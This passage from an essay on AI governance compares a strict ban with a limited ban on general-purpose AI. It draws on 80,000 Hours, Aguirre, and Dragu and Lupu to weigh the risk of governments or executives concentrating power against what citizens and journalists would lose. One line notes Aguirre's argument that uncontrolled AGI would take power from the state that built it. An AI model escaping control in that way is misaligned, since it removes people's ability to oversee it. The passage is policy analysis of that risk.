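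80,000 Hours describes a related danger that can arise without a ban. If officials restrict access to dangerous AI so that criminals can't use it, a few executives or officials may end up with far more capable systems than everyone else. More government oversight of AI companies could also make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

One solution is a ban with no exemptions. Aguirre argues that governments have good reason to accept this, because uncontrolled AGI would take power from whichever state built it. That may persuade a leader who thinks AGI would be uncontrollable, but a leader who expects AGI to obey him has a reason to seek an exemption. An army might also demand an exemption because it suspects that a rival country is breaking the ban.

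Outside inspectors and separate reports to the courts and the legislature could make an exemption harder to hide. If a government keeps advanced AI, sharing access to it would be a useful second defence. 80,000 Hours suggests that when wide access is unsafe, several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, should have access to the best systems. This would make it harder for the government to gain an advantage that nobody else understood.

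The strict ban would remove more uses of AI than the limited ban if everyone obeyed it, but it could also give a cheating government a larger advantage. Under the limited ban, journalists, companies and opposition parties would still have today's general-purpose models. An agency that secretly built AGI would be well ahead of them, but they would have some similar tools. Under the strict ban they would not, so even a secretly kept copy of an ordinary language model could give the agency an advantage in reading messages, writing propaganda and managing files.

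### What citizens would lose

General-purpose models can help people resist concentrated power as well as create it. A small newspaper can use one to search thousands of pages of government contracts, and a tenant can use one to understand a legal threat. 80,000 Hours recommends developing AI that helps people reason and coordinate, and Aguirre suggests that residents could question a system that summarised the views of their city. The strict ban would forbid these tools along with a government's language models.

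The strict ban would also forbid Aguirre's loyal assistants, because they would need to understand many kinds of requests. His proposals for spreading power therefore fit the limited ban much better. But he also wants to restrict the public release of powerful models, so many citizens would have to use assistants that a company or public body controlled. Without independent audits, they might not know whether an assistant was loyal to them.

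A ban would also take useful tools from governments. A language model that replaced most of the clerks reading intercepted messages could help a fearful ruler more than a chatbot helped any one opponent. In Dragu and Lupu's model, a ruler is safest when he can choose which technologies his opponents may use. An autocrat could keep language models for his officials and block them for everyone else, so his citizens might lose little under a strict ban that he also obeyed, while citizens of a democracy, who can use the models freely, would lose more.

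The strict ban would still leave many defensive tools available. Narrow software can detect an altered photograph, search for unusual payments in public accounts or warn users about a fraudulent website. Encrypted messaging doesn't need AI. People could keep using these tools to investigate officials and organise protests, unless their government banned the tools for other reasons.
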